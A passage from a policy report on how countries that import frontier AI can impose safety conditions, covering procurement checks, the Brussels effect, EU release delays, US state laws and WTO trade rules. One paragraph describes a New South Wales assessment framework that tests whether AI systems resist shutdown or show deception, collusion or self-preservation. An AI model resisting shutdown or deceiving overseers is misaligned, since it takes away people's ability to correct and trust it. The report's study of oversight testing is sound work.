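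Financial regulation is the best evidence for this view. Schwab and colleagues found that five documents on AI for the financial sector, none of them a statute, contain more than a quarter of all the recommendations backed by a body with enforcement powers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. An institution that ignores this risks its licence. The review covers the developer's own practices, so the central bank is trying to influence a foreign company over which it may have no direct power.

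But the bank can only pass on what its supplier is willing to show. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) examined how the EU's law affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*. They warn that customers may be unable to get complete information from an AI vendor because of intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights. Their study relies on documents and business scenarios, so it does not show how often this happens. They also describe European customers who use contracts to pass AI Act requirements on to African suppliers. Those customers have leverage over their suppliers that a Kenyan bank buying from a frontier developer lacks.

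The law may also miss local firms. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports a Korean lawyer's warning about lenders that build AI tools to screen loan applications. These lenders could claim that they provide loans rather than AI, and so have no duties under the AI Basic Act, not even to tell applicants that AI is assessing them. The lawyer did not say this reading was correct, but asked the government to rule it out, which a clearer definition would do.

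Other limits are harder to fix. When people use ChatGPT directly, there may be no local firm between them and OpenAI to regulate as a deployer. Existing duties also depend on the events legislators had in mind. If a model fails without causing a data breach, an outage or a suspicious transaction, a bank may not have to report anything. Of the 97 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in rules for particular sectors, only four concern evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none of those is enforceable.

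Requirements on deployers therefore work well for the properties of a system's outputs in regulated work, such as whether a lender's system treats applicants fairly. They can address model properties and developer practices only as far as suppliers cooperate. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot deal with every risk of general-purpose AI, and want countries to set international standards together to influence developers.

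### Buying on conditions

Some governments already attach testing conditions to the AI they buy. Japan's 2026 guideline on generative AI requires public bodies to use check sheets that set testing requirements for suppliers. Officials verify the system before release and again after a major model update. The second check matters because a supplier can replace the model behind a service without changing the contract.

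New South Wales, an Australian state, requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that covers the model as well as its outputs. It includes whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear only four times in the mapping, and three of those are in this framework. An agency with only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read the replies, will struggle to answer such questions without evidence from the developer. The framework gives the agency a reason to ask for that evidence before it buys.

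South Korea may add a similar check. One of the bills 안 describes would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI and to control the system's access to their data.

Leicht distinguishes terms that require evidence from a supplier from terms that favour domestic suppliers, and Schwab and colleagues found no example of terms that favour domestic suppliers. Terms that require evidence can cover all three targets, including how a developer protects its weights, if the developer agrees to them. But they bind only companies that sell to the government, so a developer that finds them too demanding can turn down the contract and keep selling to everyone else in the country.

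## Do one market's rules change what developers do everywhere?

A country may benefit from safety rules that it never passed. If the EU gets a developer to change a model, and the developer finds it cheaper to sell the changed model everywhere, a hospital in Kenya gets the same improvement as one in Germany. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. EU rules on chemicals, food and privacy have spread far beyond Europe this way, but the effect occurs only where companies would rather sell one product than two, and AI developers can often offer separate versions quite cheaply.

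### Bradford's five conditions

Companies must meet California's strict consumer and environmental rules to sell there, and many apply those rules to everything they make because a single production process costs less. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that the EU has the same influence worldwide, without needing other governments to agree. Bradford credits EU rules, for example, with the disappearance of soft-plastic toys from McDonald's meals in America.

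Companies that have changed their products to meet an EU rule have a reason to lobby at home for the same rule, so that domestic rivals bear the same cost. Bradford calls the change in company behaviour the de facto Brussels effect and the copying of EU law by other governments the de jure effect. Other governments often don't copy EU law, and on Bradford's account they don't have to, because companies already follow the EU rule.

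Bradford sets five conditions:

- The market must be so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
- The government needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to enforce what it passes.
- It must be willing to pass strict rules, since a company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere changes nothing for a lax one.
- The rules must apply to something that can't move away. An investor can shift capital to another country, but European consumers stay in Europe.
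- The product must be hard to split by market, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says that which EU rules spread is mostly explained by non-divisibility, meaning that companies can't or don't want to operate differently in each market. Sometimes the barrier is legal. Two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority in effect decides for everyone. Sometimes separating a service by country is technically difficult or too expensive to be worthwhile. Some companies also want a uniform brand and don't want customers elsewhere to think Europeans get better treatment.

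For frontier AI, the EU meets the first four conditions reasonably well. Regulatory capacity is the weakest of these because the Commission has so few evaluators. A developer can't escape the AI Act by training its models outside the EU. The fifth condition, non-divisibility, is much less certain, because a chatbot's developer can usually tell roughly where a user is and change the service to match, as xAI did with Grok.

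### The 2022 forecast

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied this theory to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. The paper, published a few months before the release of ChatGPT, tentatively forecast that parts of the Act would spread both through companies and through other countries' laws.

In "The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung were most confident that EU rules would spread for the systems the AI Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought credit scoring was less likely to follow EU rules elsewhere, because lenders already adapt it to each region. They considered the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity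 good candidates to spread.

Their main reason was the cost of keeping two versions. Some rules force a company into what they call "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early on and then maintaining two sets of technology side by side. A company that has already paid for the compliant version may prefer to sell it everywhere.

The proposal did not yet regulate general-purpose models, which the forecast calls foundation models. Siegmann and Anderljung still thought the effect might reach these models, because developers would want products others build on them to meet EU requirements by default. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act, since China had adopted EU-inspired laws before.

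### What a developer would compare

A made-up developer shows how the choice works. All the figures that follow are illustrative, although the revenue is on the scale of the largest developers in late 2026. Suppose the company has revenue of €50 billion a year, a fifth of it from the EU, and keeps half of its revenue after paying to serve its customers. Its profit on this measure is €5 billion a year from the EU and €20 billion from everywhere else.

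Suppose that the EU adopts one of three rules. A training rule requires the developer to remove material on dangerous pathogens from the training data. The model becomes slightly worse for biologists, and the developer loses 1 percent of its profit wherever it sells that model. An output rule requires the chatbot to refuse a popular category of requests, which costs 2 percent of profit. A waiting period delays each new model's release for some weeks after the developer files its documents, which costs 3 percent.

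| Illustrative yearly cost, € million | Training rule | Output filter | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the rule | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit lost in the EU | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Profit lost elsewhere, if the rule applies there too | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Extra cost of a separate EU version | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total if the developer complies everywhere** | **350** | **520** | **770** |
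| **Total if it complies only in the EU** | **2,150** | **130** | **175** |
| **Total if it leaves the EU** | **5,000** | **5,000** | **5,000** |

The developer pays to meet the rule and loses some European profit whether it complies worldwide or only in Europe. Its choice therefore depends only on the profit it would lose elsewhere and the extra cost of a separate version. It applies the training rule worldwide because training and running a second model costs €2 billion, ten times what it would lose by selling the changed model everywhere. It limits the filter and the waiting period to Europe because it can switch either of them by location for almost nothing.

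Market size determines whether the developer complies at all. A country that provides 1 percent of the developer's revenue brings it €250 million a year in profit. If that country alone adopted the training rule, the cheapest way to comply would cost €350 million, and the developer would do better to leave. The output filter would cost about €35 million, so the developer would comply. Smaller importers' actual successes have been similar. For example, the changes Italy won from OpenAI required no new model. But if the developer already complied with the training rule in the EU, the small country would benefit without adopting the rule itself.

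The result for the training rule may not hold, because developers shape much of a model's behaviour after the main training run, in a cheaper stage called post-training. If the company could remove the dangerous knowledge from a European copy for €100 million, the local version would cost €250 million in total, less than worldwide compliance. Rules therefore spread best when a developer must act on them before the expensive part of training, which may not be true of some rules about a model's capabilities.

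Developer practices are the hardest to vary by market. The same weights serve customers on several continents, so securing the copy in Frankfurt does little good if a thief can take the one in Virginia. The results of a test for dangerous capabilities also apply to the model wherever the developer sells it. After a bad result, the developer can still respond in only one market, for example by adding a filter for European users.

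The developer could also ignore the rule. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would cost this company €1.5 billion. If it cared only about money, it would ignore the training rule, which costs €350 million to follow, whenever it thought the chance of the full fine was below about 23 percent. Repeat fines, a withdrawal request and damage to its reputation would make ignoring the rule less attractive. Still, if the Commission rarely enforces a rule, developers have little reason to follow it in Europe, let alone elsewhere.

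### Delayed and withheld models

The best data on how developers have responded come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research institute where Anderljung was head of policy when the 2022 forecast appeared. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and Britain as soon as it reached the United States and, if not, the likeliest reason, judged from public sources.

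The companies delayed or withheld at least 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, 68 cases in total. The total seems to count a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 releases are about 41 and 26. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. In nine others, the main cause seems to have been something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The attributions rest partly on companies' public statements, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for delays.

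Data protection law was the main reason developers held back releases, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain. But customers rarely had to wait for the most capable model. Britain got the leading model on Epoch AI's index without delay throughout the period. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but European developers could use the model through the API from the start.

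The comparison with Britain is useful because Britain kept the EU's GDPR when it left, so the two markets have very similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applies to training. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU but released them in Britain, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta complained of "unpredictable" regulation. European companies couldn't use the models under the open licence either, though Meta promised them a text-only version.

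OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT, shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a delay. OpenAI launched it in Britain in early October 2024 but not in the EU, and reports said the company blamed the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the link doubtful. Press accounts cited the Act's ban on inferring people's emotions, but that ban covers only workplaces and schools and did not apply until February 2025. On 22 October OpenAI announced that it would bring the feature to the EU.

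Most of these delays seem to belong in the table's waiting-period column. A developer can release on different dates in different markets at almost no expense, so a European obstacle to release changes little for customers elsewhere.

The personal data cases fit the table less well. A limit on the data a company may use is a training rule, which should spread according to the illustrative figures, but the companies in these cases held models back from Europe. By the time a regulator objects, the developer has already paid for the training run, and delaying a release by some weeks costs far less than training again. The companies also seem not to have known exactly what the law required. Meta probably lost little revenue by skipping Europe, because its Llama models were free to download. A training rule seems likely to spread only if developers understand it before they start training.

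GovAI's method can't detect the Brussels effect. If a developer had changed its training data worldwide to satisfy a European regulator, it could have released the model everywhere on the same day, and the model would be counted as not delayed. One would therefore expect a low rate of delay whether EU rules had spread widely or changed nothing.

The study also provides little evidence about the AI Act's effects so far. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed or blocked a release, and Figueiredo (2026) made this the main point of *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, a report for the legal news service MLex. But the data end in May 2026, so they cover only ten months in which the duties on general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could fine a developer for breaking them.

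Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their compliance departments and had more reason to sell widely, and that regulators had clarified the rules. However, Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules when they delay products. Both findings may be true, because these products include many tools other than language models, and some companies blame the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Some companies may also delay products to pressure regulators, and GovAI's categories probably would not distinguish those delays from ones caused by real legal doubt.

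### Safety frameworks and American state laws

Leading developers now publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which severe risks they test for and what they will do about them. The EU's Code of Practice calls for the same thing, but it probably did not cause the practice, because twenty AI companies signed up to such frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, more than a year before the Code was ready. The companies knew that the AI Act was about to become law, so they may have acted partly in anticipation, but its duties were then too broad to specify what a framework should contain.

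*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the Code's safety chapter with the Seoul commitments, a proposal by Anthropic and six American state bills. All nine require or promise a published safety framework, an assessment of the model's risks and steps to reduce them. CSIS also found that the state bills that became law were modest ones that resembled what companies already did, while most of the more demanding ones failed.

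Companies may still not do what their frameworks promise. More companies have frameworks than report substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with bioterrorism. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven firms reported such tests.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the law most likely to have been copied from the EU rules. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's Code also sets shorter deadlines for more serious incidents, ranging from two to 15 days. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois has since approved a similar bill, SB 315.

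However, the differences between the state laws and the AI Act suggest that the state laws had another origin, since legislators working from the European text would probably have kept more of it. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, from companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The computing threshold is the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which came before the AI Act and which the EU's negotiators used as a reference point. South Korea uses it too. The state laws also count only catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU adds harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

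The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement amid industry opposition. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement, so it goes further than the EU's AI Act itself, which lets companies do the evaluation in-house.

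CSIS describes the similarity as "coevolution" and concludes that it probably doesn't come from a Brussels effect. The same people and organisations worked on several of these texts at about the same time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired the group that drafted the Code's measures on technical risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that California drew on for its later law. Many of the same companies and campaign groups lobbied in both the EU and California.

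The evidence fits coevolution better than Bradford's explanation of the de jure effect, in which exporters ask their own government to adopt the EU's rule so that domestic competitors have to follow it too. Frontier developers have few purely domestic competitors, and in New York and California the industry pushed for weaker laws. This judgement is based on dates, wording and personnel, and CSIS allows that EU policy may have had some influence. A closer comparison of drafts could show who proposed which clause.

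Crum (2025) expected something like this in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. Crum thinks AI regulation resembles what political scientists call experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same uncertain problem, none sets the rules for the others, and each watches the rest and copies selectively. The GDPR could build on decades of privacy law, but the risks of AI are less settled, and Crum finds the AI Act procedural and open-ended as a result. An instruction to assess and reduce systemic risks gives other governments much less to copy than a numerical limit on a chemical would.

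For an importing country, how far the state laws reach matters more than where they come from. An American developer can stop selling a model in Europe much more easily than it can stop doing business in California. If California's SB 53 gets it to publish a better safety framework, a regulator in Nairobi can read that framework too. Importers can't rely on this, because the Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override the states.

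### Traces of the Act in company documents

If the AI Act were changing practice around the world, some of the change should be visible on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million cards, the pages where owners describe a model, dataset or application, and found that only 1,394 (0.033 percent) mention the Act. Of these, 1,129 contain statements about compliance and responsibility, usually a few sentences in which the owner claims to comply or passes responsibility to users.

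The count is weak evidence about frontier developers, because owners may comply without saying so and many uploads are small adaptations to which the duties on model developers hardly apply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still find the contrast with the GDPR striking, since developers commonly report complying with it.

They also found one of the few cases in which a developer named the Act as a reason for a worldwide change. The developer of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 withdrew its support for both, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. But it also wanted to tidy up its range of models, and giving up two old image models is much cheaper than changing a new frontier model.

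Privacy policies provide clearer evidence, because European regulators have had longer to act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 model developers in five countries, up to August 2025. GDPR vocabulary is widespread in these documents. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese company, names a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how to use personal data, and several developers replaced "personal information" with the European term "personal data".

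Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR's Brussels effect continues. In their data, developers also split their policies by region. OpenAI has a separate European privacy policy, and xAI put Europeans' rights in an addendum in February 2025. The GDPR's vocabulary seems to have spread more widely than the rights it gives people.

The dates suggest that enforcement against a single company has more effect than a law's existence. About a month after Italy acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI explained its legal basis for using data. xAI added a section for Europe almost three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data to train Grok. Tao and colleagues stress that these are correlations, but Italy had demanded this kind of explanation from OpenAI before it let ChatGPT return, so there is good reason to think the regulator caused OpenAI's change.

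Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the AI Act. This is hardly surprising, because the documents stop in the month when the Act's duties on general-purpose models began, and a privacy policy is an odd place to describe tests for dangerous capabilities.

Corporate disclosures that cite the EU AI Act don't establish that companies follow its rules outside the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, draws on Thomson Reuters Foundation data about almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the Act have their headquarters outside the EU, and the United States has more of them than any other non-EU country. But an American firm with European customers has good reason to cite the Act even if it changes nothing at home. Finding a Brussels effect would require asking these companies what they changed for customers outside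 the EU. According to the article, some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

Public disclosure is the one requirement that a company can't confine to Europe, because anyone in the world can read and use the training-data summaries that the EU AI Act requires. The Act led to such a summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, though not a frontier one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the model's technical report, mentions a public summary that follows the European Commission's template and a second document prepared for the Code of Practice. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act covers a Swiss model that Europeans can download.

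The training data summaries have given the public less information than they should. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but didn't say which version they had used. Without the version, outsiders can't work out which pages went into the model. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, though the template calls for them.

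Developers may have been vague because anyone in the world can read the summaries. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments to train Claude, and a full list of the websites a developer used would help other plaintiffs in American courts. Giving the same information to the Commission in a confidential file would be less risky. Publication informs other countries without any effort from them, but it also gives developers a reason to disclose less.

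### The EU weakens its own rules

Bradford expected that any limits on the EU's regulatory power would probably come from inside the EU. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk rules as part of a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to the newsletter AI Central, they delayed the rules because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The deal had nearly collapsed a week earlier over the treatment of industrial AI.

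American pressure may have contributed. Crum wrote in 2025 that objections from the Trump administration, and similar ones from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider a pause. The missing standards would have been a problem even without American pressure, so it is hard to say how much difference it made.

The central part of Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast was that the high-risk rules were the most likely to spread. Those rules have been postponed, so this can't be tested until companies have to follow them. The duties on frontier models were not postponed.

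Even so, a developer that has seen one part of the Act delayed may expect other parts to change. It can drop a filter or a waiting period for European users at any time, but it can't easily undo a decision about the data or design of a model that it sells everywhere. Doubt about a rule's future therefore makes complying only locally more attractive, even for rules that developers would otherwise follow everywhere.

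Markeviciute reports that the European Parliament is also considering a Digital Omnibus, which would make the EU's data rules easier for AI developers to follow. Data protection law caused most of the delays that GovAI counted, so the change would probably bring some models to Europe sooner. But because it would relax a condition of market access, it would give developers no new reason to change the models they sell elsewhere.

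## Do WTO rules on product standards permit safety conditions on AI models?

A country that sets conditions on foreign models must also comply with its trade treaties. Nearly every importing jurisdiction belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have agreed to limits on the product rules they may apply to each other's exports. Most of those limits are in the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), in force since 1995. Only governments can bring complaints under it, so OpenAI could not bring a WTO case against Kenya, but the United States could bring one to protect OpenAI's business.

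No WTO panel has ruled on an AI measure, so lawyers reason from cases about cigarettes, tuna and sardines. Those cases suggest that an importer can require a model to pass safety tests if the tests are based on the model's risk and not its origin. They are less clear about rules on a developer's conduct.

To see how the legal tests apply, suppose a country with no frontier developer forbids the supply of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless two conditions are met. An approved laboratory must find that the model can't give serious help with, say, biological weapons, and the developer must protect the weights to a set security standard.

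### When a model counts as a good

The TBT Agreement covers all industrial and agricultural products, but its first annex excludes services. The agreement therefore applies most clearly to a model inside a car, a robot or a medical device. The device is a good, and a rule on how its software must perform is the same kind of rule as one on a car's brakes. 고 (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, takes much the same view of the EU's rules on AI in regulated products. 고 is a Korean trade ministry official who wrote the article in a personal capacity.

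A program sold on a disc is a good because the disc is one, but WTO members have argued since the late 1990s about whether the same program is a good when it is downloaded. The case for treating an open-weight model as a good is fairly strong, since the user receives and keeps a complete copy and can run it without the supplier.

A chatbot or an API looks much more like a service, because the customer never receives the model. Most commercial use of closed frontier models takes this form, so a large part of the market falls under the WTO's separate agreement on services. A single measure can still fall under both that agreement and the rules on goods. In *Canada – Periodicals* (1997), Canada defended a tax on certain magazines as a measure about advertising services. The Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in WTO disputes, ruled that the rules on goods applied as well. The hypothetical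 rule covers every form of supply, so a complaining government could challenge it under the TBT Agreement wherever it keeps out devices or, perhaps, downloads.

고 sees a practical problem with this split. Governments must tell other WTO members about planned product rules, but a notification limited to the physical goods would leave out much of an AI rule's effect on trade.

Article 1.4 of the TBT Agreement excludes the specifications that public bodies write for their own purchases, so the agreement doesn't limit the checks that Japan and New South Wales make before they buy AI. A separate agreement on government procurement covers such purchases, but it binds only the WTO members that have signed it.

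### Whether rules on training and security are product rules

The tests in Article 2 apply only to a "technical regulation". The annex defines this as a mandatory document that lays down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". In *EC – Asbestos* (2001) and *EC – Sardines* (2002), the Appellate Body derived three criteria from this definition. The document must apply to an identifiable product, lay down characteristics of that product, and be compulsory. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) argues that the EU AI Act meets all three, because it applies to products that use AI, sets characteristics for those products according to their risk, and is binding.

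The capability test in the hypothetical rule also seems to meet the criteria for a technical regulation. The computing threshold identifies the product. In *Asbestos*, the Appellate Body accepted that a rule can state a characteristic negatively, as France did when it banned products containing asbestos fibres. A rule that a model must not be able to help with a biological weapon has the same form, although evaluators can rule out a capability far less reliably than laboratories can detect a fibre.

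The security requirement, however, raises an old dispute among WTO members over whether the agreement covers rules on production methods that leave no trace in the product. A pesticide leaves a trace in fruit, but canned tuna is the same whether or not the boat that caught it harmed dolphins. Much of the argument concerns the phrase "their related" in the definition.

The Appellate Body came close to the question in *EC – Seal Products* (2014). The EU had banned seal products but exempted those from traditional Inuit hunts, so identical skins were legal or illegal depending on who had killed the seal and why. The Appellate Body held that the hunter's identity and the purpose of the hunt were not product characteristics. It said a production method counts as "related" to a product's characteristics only if it has a sufficient connection with them, but it did not decide whether the hunting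 rules met that test.

A rule on training data would probably pass that test, because removing material on pathogens changes the weights and what the model can do. A rule on laboratory security probably would not, because a model kept in a guarded data centre gives the same answers as an identical model on a badly protected server. The security rule is therefore more like a condition on who hunted a seal than a condition on whether a product contains asbestos.

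One WTO panel ruling, however, could support treating "secured against theft" as a characteristic of a model. In a 2024 dispute between Malaysia and the EU over palm oil, the panel treated a biofuel's eligibility to count as renewable as a product characteristic, even though that depends largely on how and where the crop grew. But panels don't have to follow one another, and the Appellate Body never reviewed this ruling.

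How the country writes its law may also determine whether the agreement covers a security requirement. The Appellate Body looked at the seal and asbestos measures as a whole, so if a rule centres on a capability test, the agreement could cover its security requirement too. The agreement covers labels more easily, because the second sentence of the definition includes labelling as it applies to a production method and omits the word "related". In *US – Tuna II (Mexico)* (2012), the Appellate Body applied the agreement to American conditions for a "dolphin-safe" label, which depend on how boats catch the fish. The agreement would probably also cover a compulsory label stating how well a developer protects its weights.

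An importing country may be worse off if its measure falls outside the TBT Agreement. A ban on a good would then fall under the WTO's general rules on goods, the GATT, which allow exceptions for measures that protect human life or public morals. The country relying on an exception has to prove that it applies, whereas under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement the complaining country has to prove its case. In the seal case, the EU relied on the public morals exception and persuaded the judges that its ban served that purpose, but it still lost because of the way it had applied the Inuit exemption.

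### Equal treatment of like products

Article 2.1 requires a country to treat imports no less favourably than "like" products made at home or in any other country. The comparison with other countries' products matters here as much as the comparison with domestic ones, because an importer of AI mostly chooses between foreign suppliers. According to the trade law scholar Du, the Appellate Body first worked out what the article means in three 2012 cases, *Clove Cigarettes*, *Tuna II* and *COOL*.

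The US law challenged in *US – Clove Cigarettes* banned clove and other flavoured cigarettes but allowed menthol ones. Most clove cigarettes sold in the United States came from Indonesia, while American companies made most of the menthol cigarettes. The Appellate Body held that products are alike if they compete closely enough for the same customers. Health risks count only as far as they affect that competition, for example by changing what consumers want. The Appellate Body found that clove and menthol cigarettes were alike on this test and that the ban favoured the American product.

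Models above and below the computing threshold would probably be alike too, because a firm choosing a model for its customer service compares price and quality and is unlikely to care how much information about pathogens either model can provide. The hypothetical rule would also put imports at a disadvantage, because local companies train only small models and every model above the threshold is foreign.

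The Appellate Body accepts a disadvantage to imports if it results exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction, meaning a difference in treatment that has a proper reason and that the country applies even-handedly. The United States banned clove cigarettes but not menthol ones, arguing that a menthol ban would leave many addicted smokers in withdrawal and encourage a black market. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because menthol also hides the harshness of tobacco and so attracts young smokers, which was the reason for banning clove.

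Under *Tuna II*, the distinction must also fit the size of the risk. The United States set strict conditions for tuna caught by chasing dolphins in the eastern Pacific, where Mexico's fleet worked, and looser ones for tuna caught elsewhere by other methods that can also kill dolphins. It lost in 2012, lost again in 2015 over a revised version, and won only in 2018, after it had matched each fishery's paperwork requirements to the risk to dolphins there.

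The computing threshold has the same weakness. Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a local company trains a much smaller one partly on the American model's answers. If the small model gives almost as much help with a pathogen, the country tests the foreign model and exempts a similarly dangerous domestic one, much as the United States exempted menthol cigarettes. A developer in a third country could benefit similarly, and the American government could complain about that too.

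The country could reduce the problem by letting its regulator test any model that shows dangerous capabilities, whatever its size, as the European Commission can when it designates a model below the EU's threshold. Even if every model that failed were foreign, the disadvantage would come from what the models can do, which is the kind of reason the Appellate Body accepts.

*COOL* concerned American labels showing where cattle and pigs were born, raised and slaughtered. Meat processors had to keep detailed records of every animal's origin, and the cheapest way to comply was to use only American animals. The Appellate Body found the rules arbitrary because much of the recorded information never reached shoppers. An AI regulator that requires extensive documentation from developers would be on safer legal ground if it used the information it collected.

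### No more restrictive than necessary

Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, "taking account of the risks non-fulfilment would create". The article lists national security and the protection of human health or safety among the legitimate aims, so preventing a biological attack plainly qualifies. The dispute would be over whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same aim.

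Panels look at how much the rule contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade, and how likely and serious the harm would be if the aim were not met. They usually then compare the rule with an alternative, which the complaining country must propose. The alternative has to restrict trade less, contribute at least as much to the aim, and be reasonably available, given its cost and technical difficulty. In *Tuna II*, Mexico proposed allowing a second, more permissive dolphin-safe label alongside the American one. The Appellate Body rejected this because the second label would have been allowed on tuna caught by chasing dolphins, so the proposal would have protected dolphins less.

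The United States might challenge the hypothetical rule by proposing that the country admit any model whose developer filters dangerous requests from local users. The country could answer that a filter leaves the capability in the model's weights. It could also point out that leading developers name help with biological weapons as a severe risk in their own safety frameworks, which would make it awkward for their government to deny the danger.

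A safety condition is judged by the protection it actually provides, however ambitious its purpose, and this is its weak point. A small country's ban on a model doesn't stop someone in a neighbouring country from using it to make a pathogen. If the ban prevents only misuse by local users, a less trade-restrictive alternative has to match only that protection. A filter combined with identity checks might do so while leaving the model on sale. The small importers that have the least influence over developers may therefore also find it hardest to defend a condition on the model itself. A condition on local outputs, such as a ban on sexual images of real people, is much easier to defend because it can achieve its aim within the country.

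WTO panels don't expect a measure to solve a problem alone. Australia won the dispute over its plain tobacco packaging, which ended in 2020, after the judges considered the packaging as part of a wider tobacco policy. The complaining countries had suggested a higher tax and a higher minimum age for buyers, but could not show that either would be an adequate substitute. A jurisdiction importing AI models could likewise point to its other safeguards, and perhaps to similar rules in neighbouring countries.

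Under Article 2.8, a technical regulation should, where appropriate, specify a product's required performance rather than its design. A capability test does this. For the security requirement, the country would do better to specify which kinds of attack the protection must withstand than to prescribe particular locks and hardware.

The country must also give exporters time to adapt. Article 2.12 requires a reasonable interval between publishing a regulation and enforcing it, and WTO ministers agreed in 2001 that this normally means at least six months. The United States allowed only three months before its ban on flavoured cigarettes took effect, and lost on this point as well. Six months is a long time when developers release new models every few months. A country can skip the interval for urgent problems of safety or national security, but it would have to show that the problem was urgent.

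### International standards and frontier safety

If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, Article 2.4 requires a country to use it as a basis for its regulation unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. In the leading case, *EC – Sardines*, Peru challenged an EU rule that reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters. The international food standard let producers sell other species, including one that Peru exports, as sardines if the label gave their origin or type, for example "Pacific sardines". The Appellate Body ruled for Peru, holding that a rule can't be based on a standard it contradicts, but it also held that the complaining country must prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate.

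International standards contain little that a country's rules on frontier models could contradict. The main AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had published 37 standards by August 2025 and was working on 47 more. They cover subjects such as terminology, risk management, bias and governance. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI and sets no limit on a model's capabilities. The country could therefore write its own capability test without breaching Article 2.4.

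An importing country has less freedom to set its own security requirements, because international standards for information security are well established. An exporter could ask why ISO/IEC 27001, which many technology companies already follow, isn't enough. The country would probably reply that this is a general management standard that was not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights.

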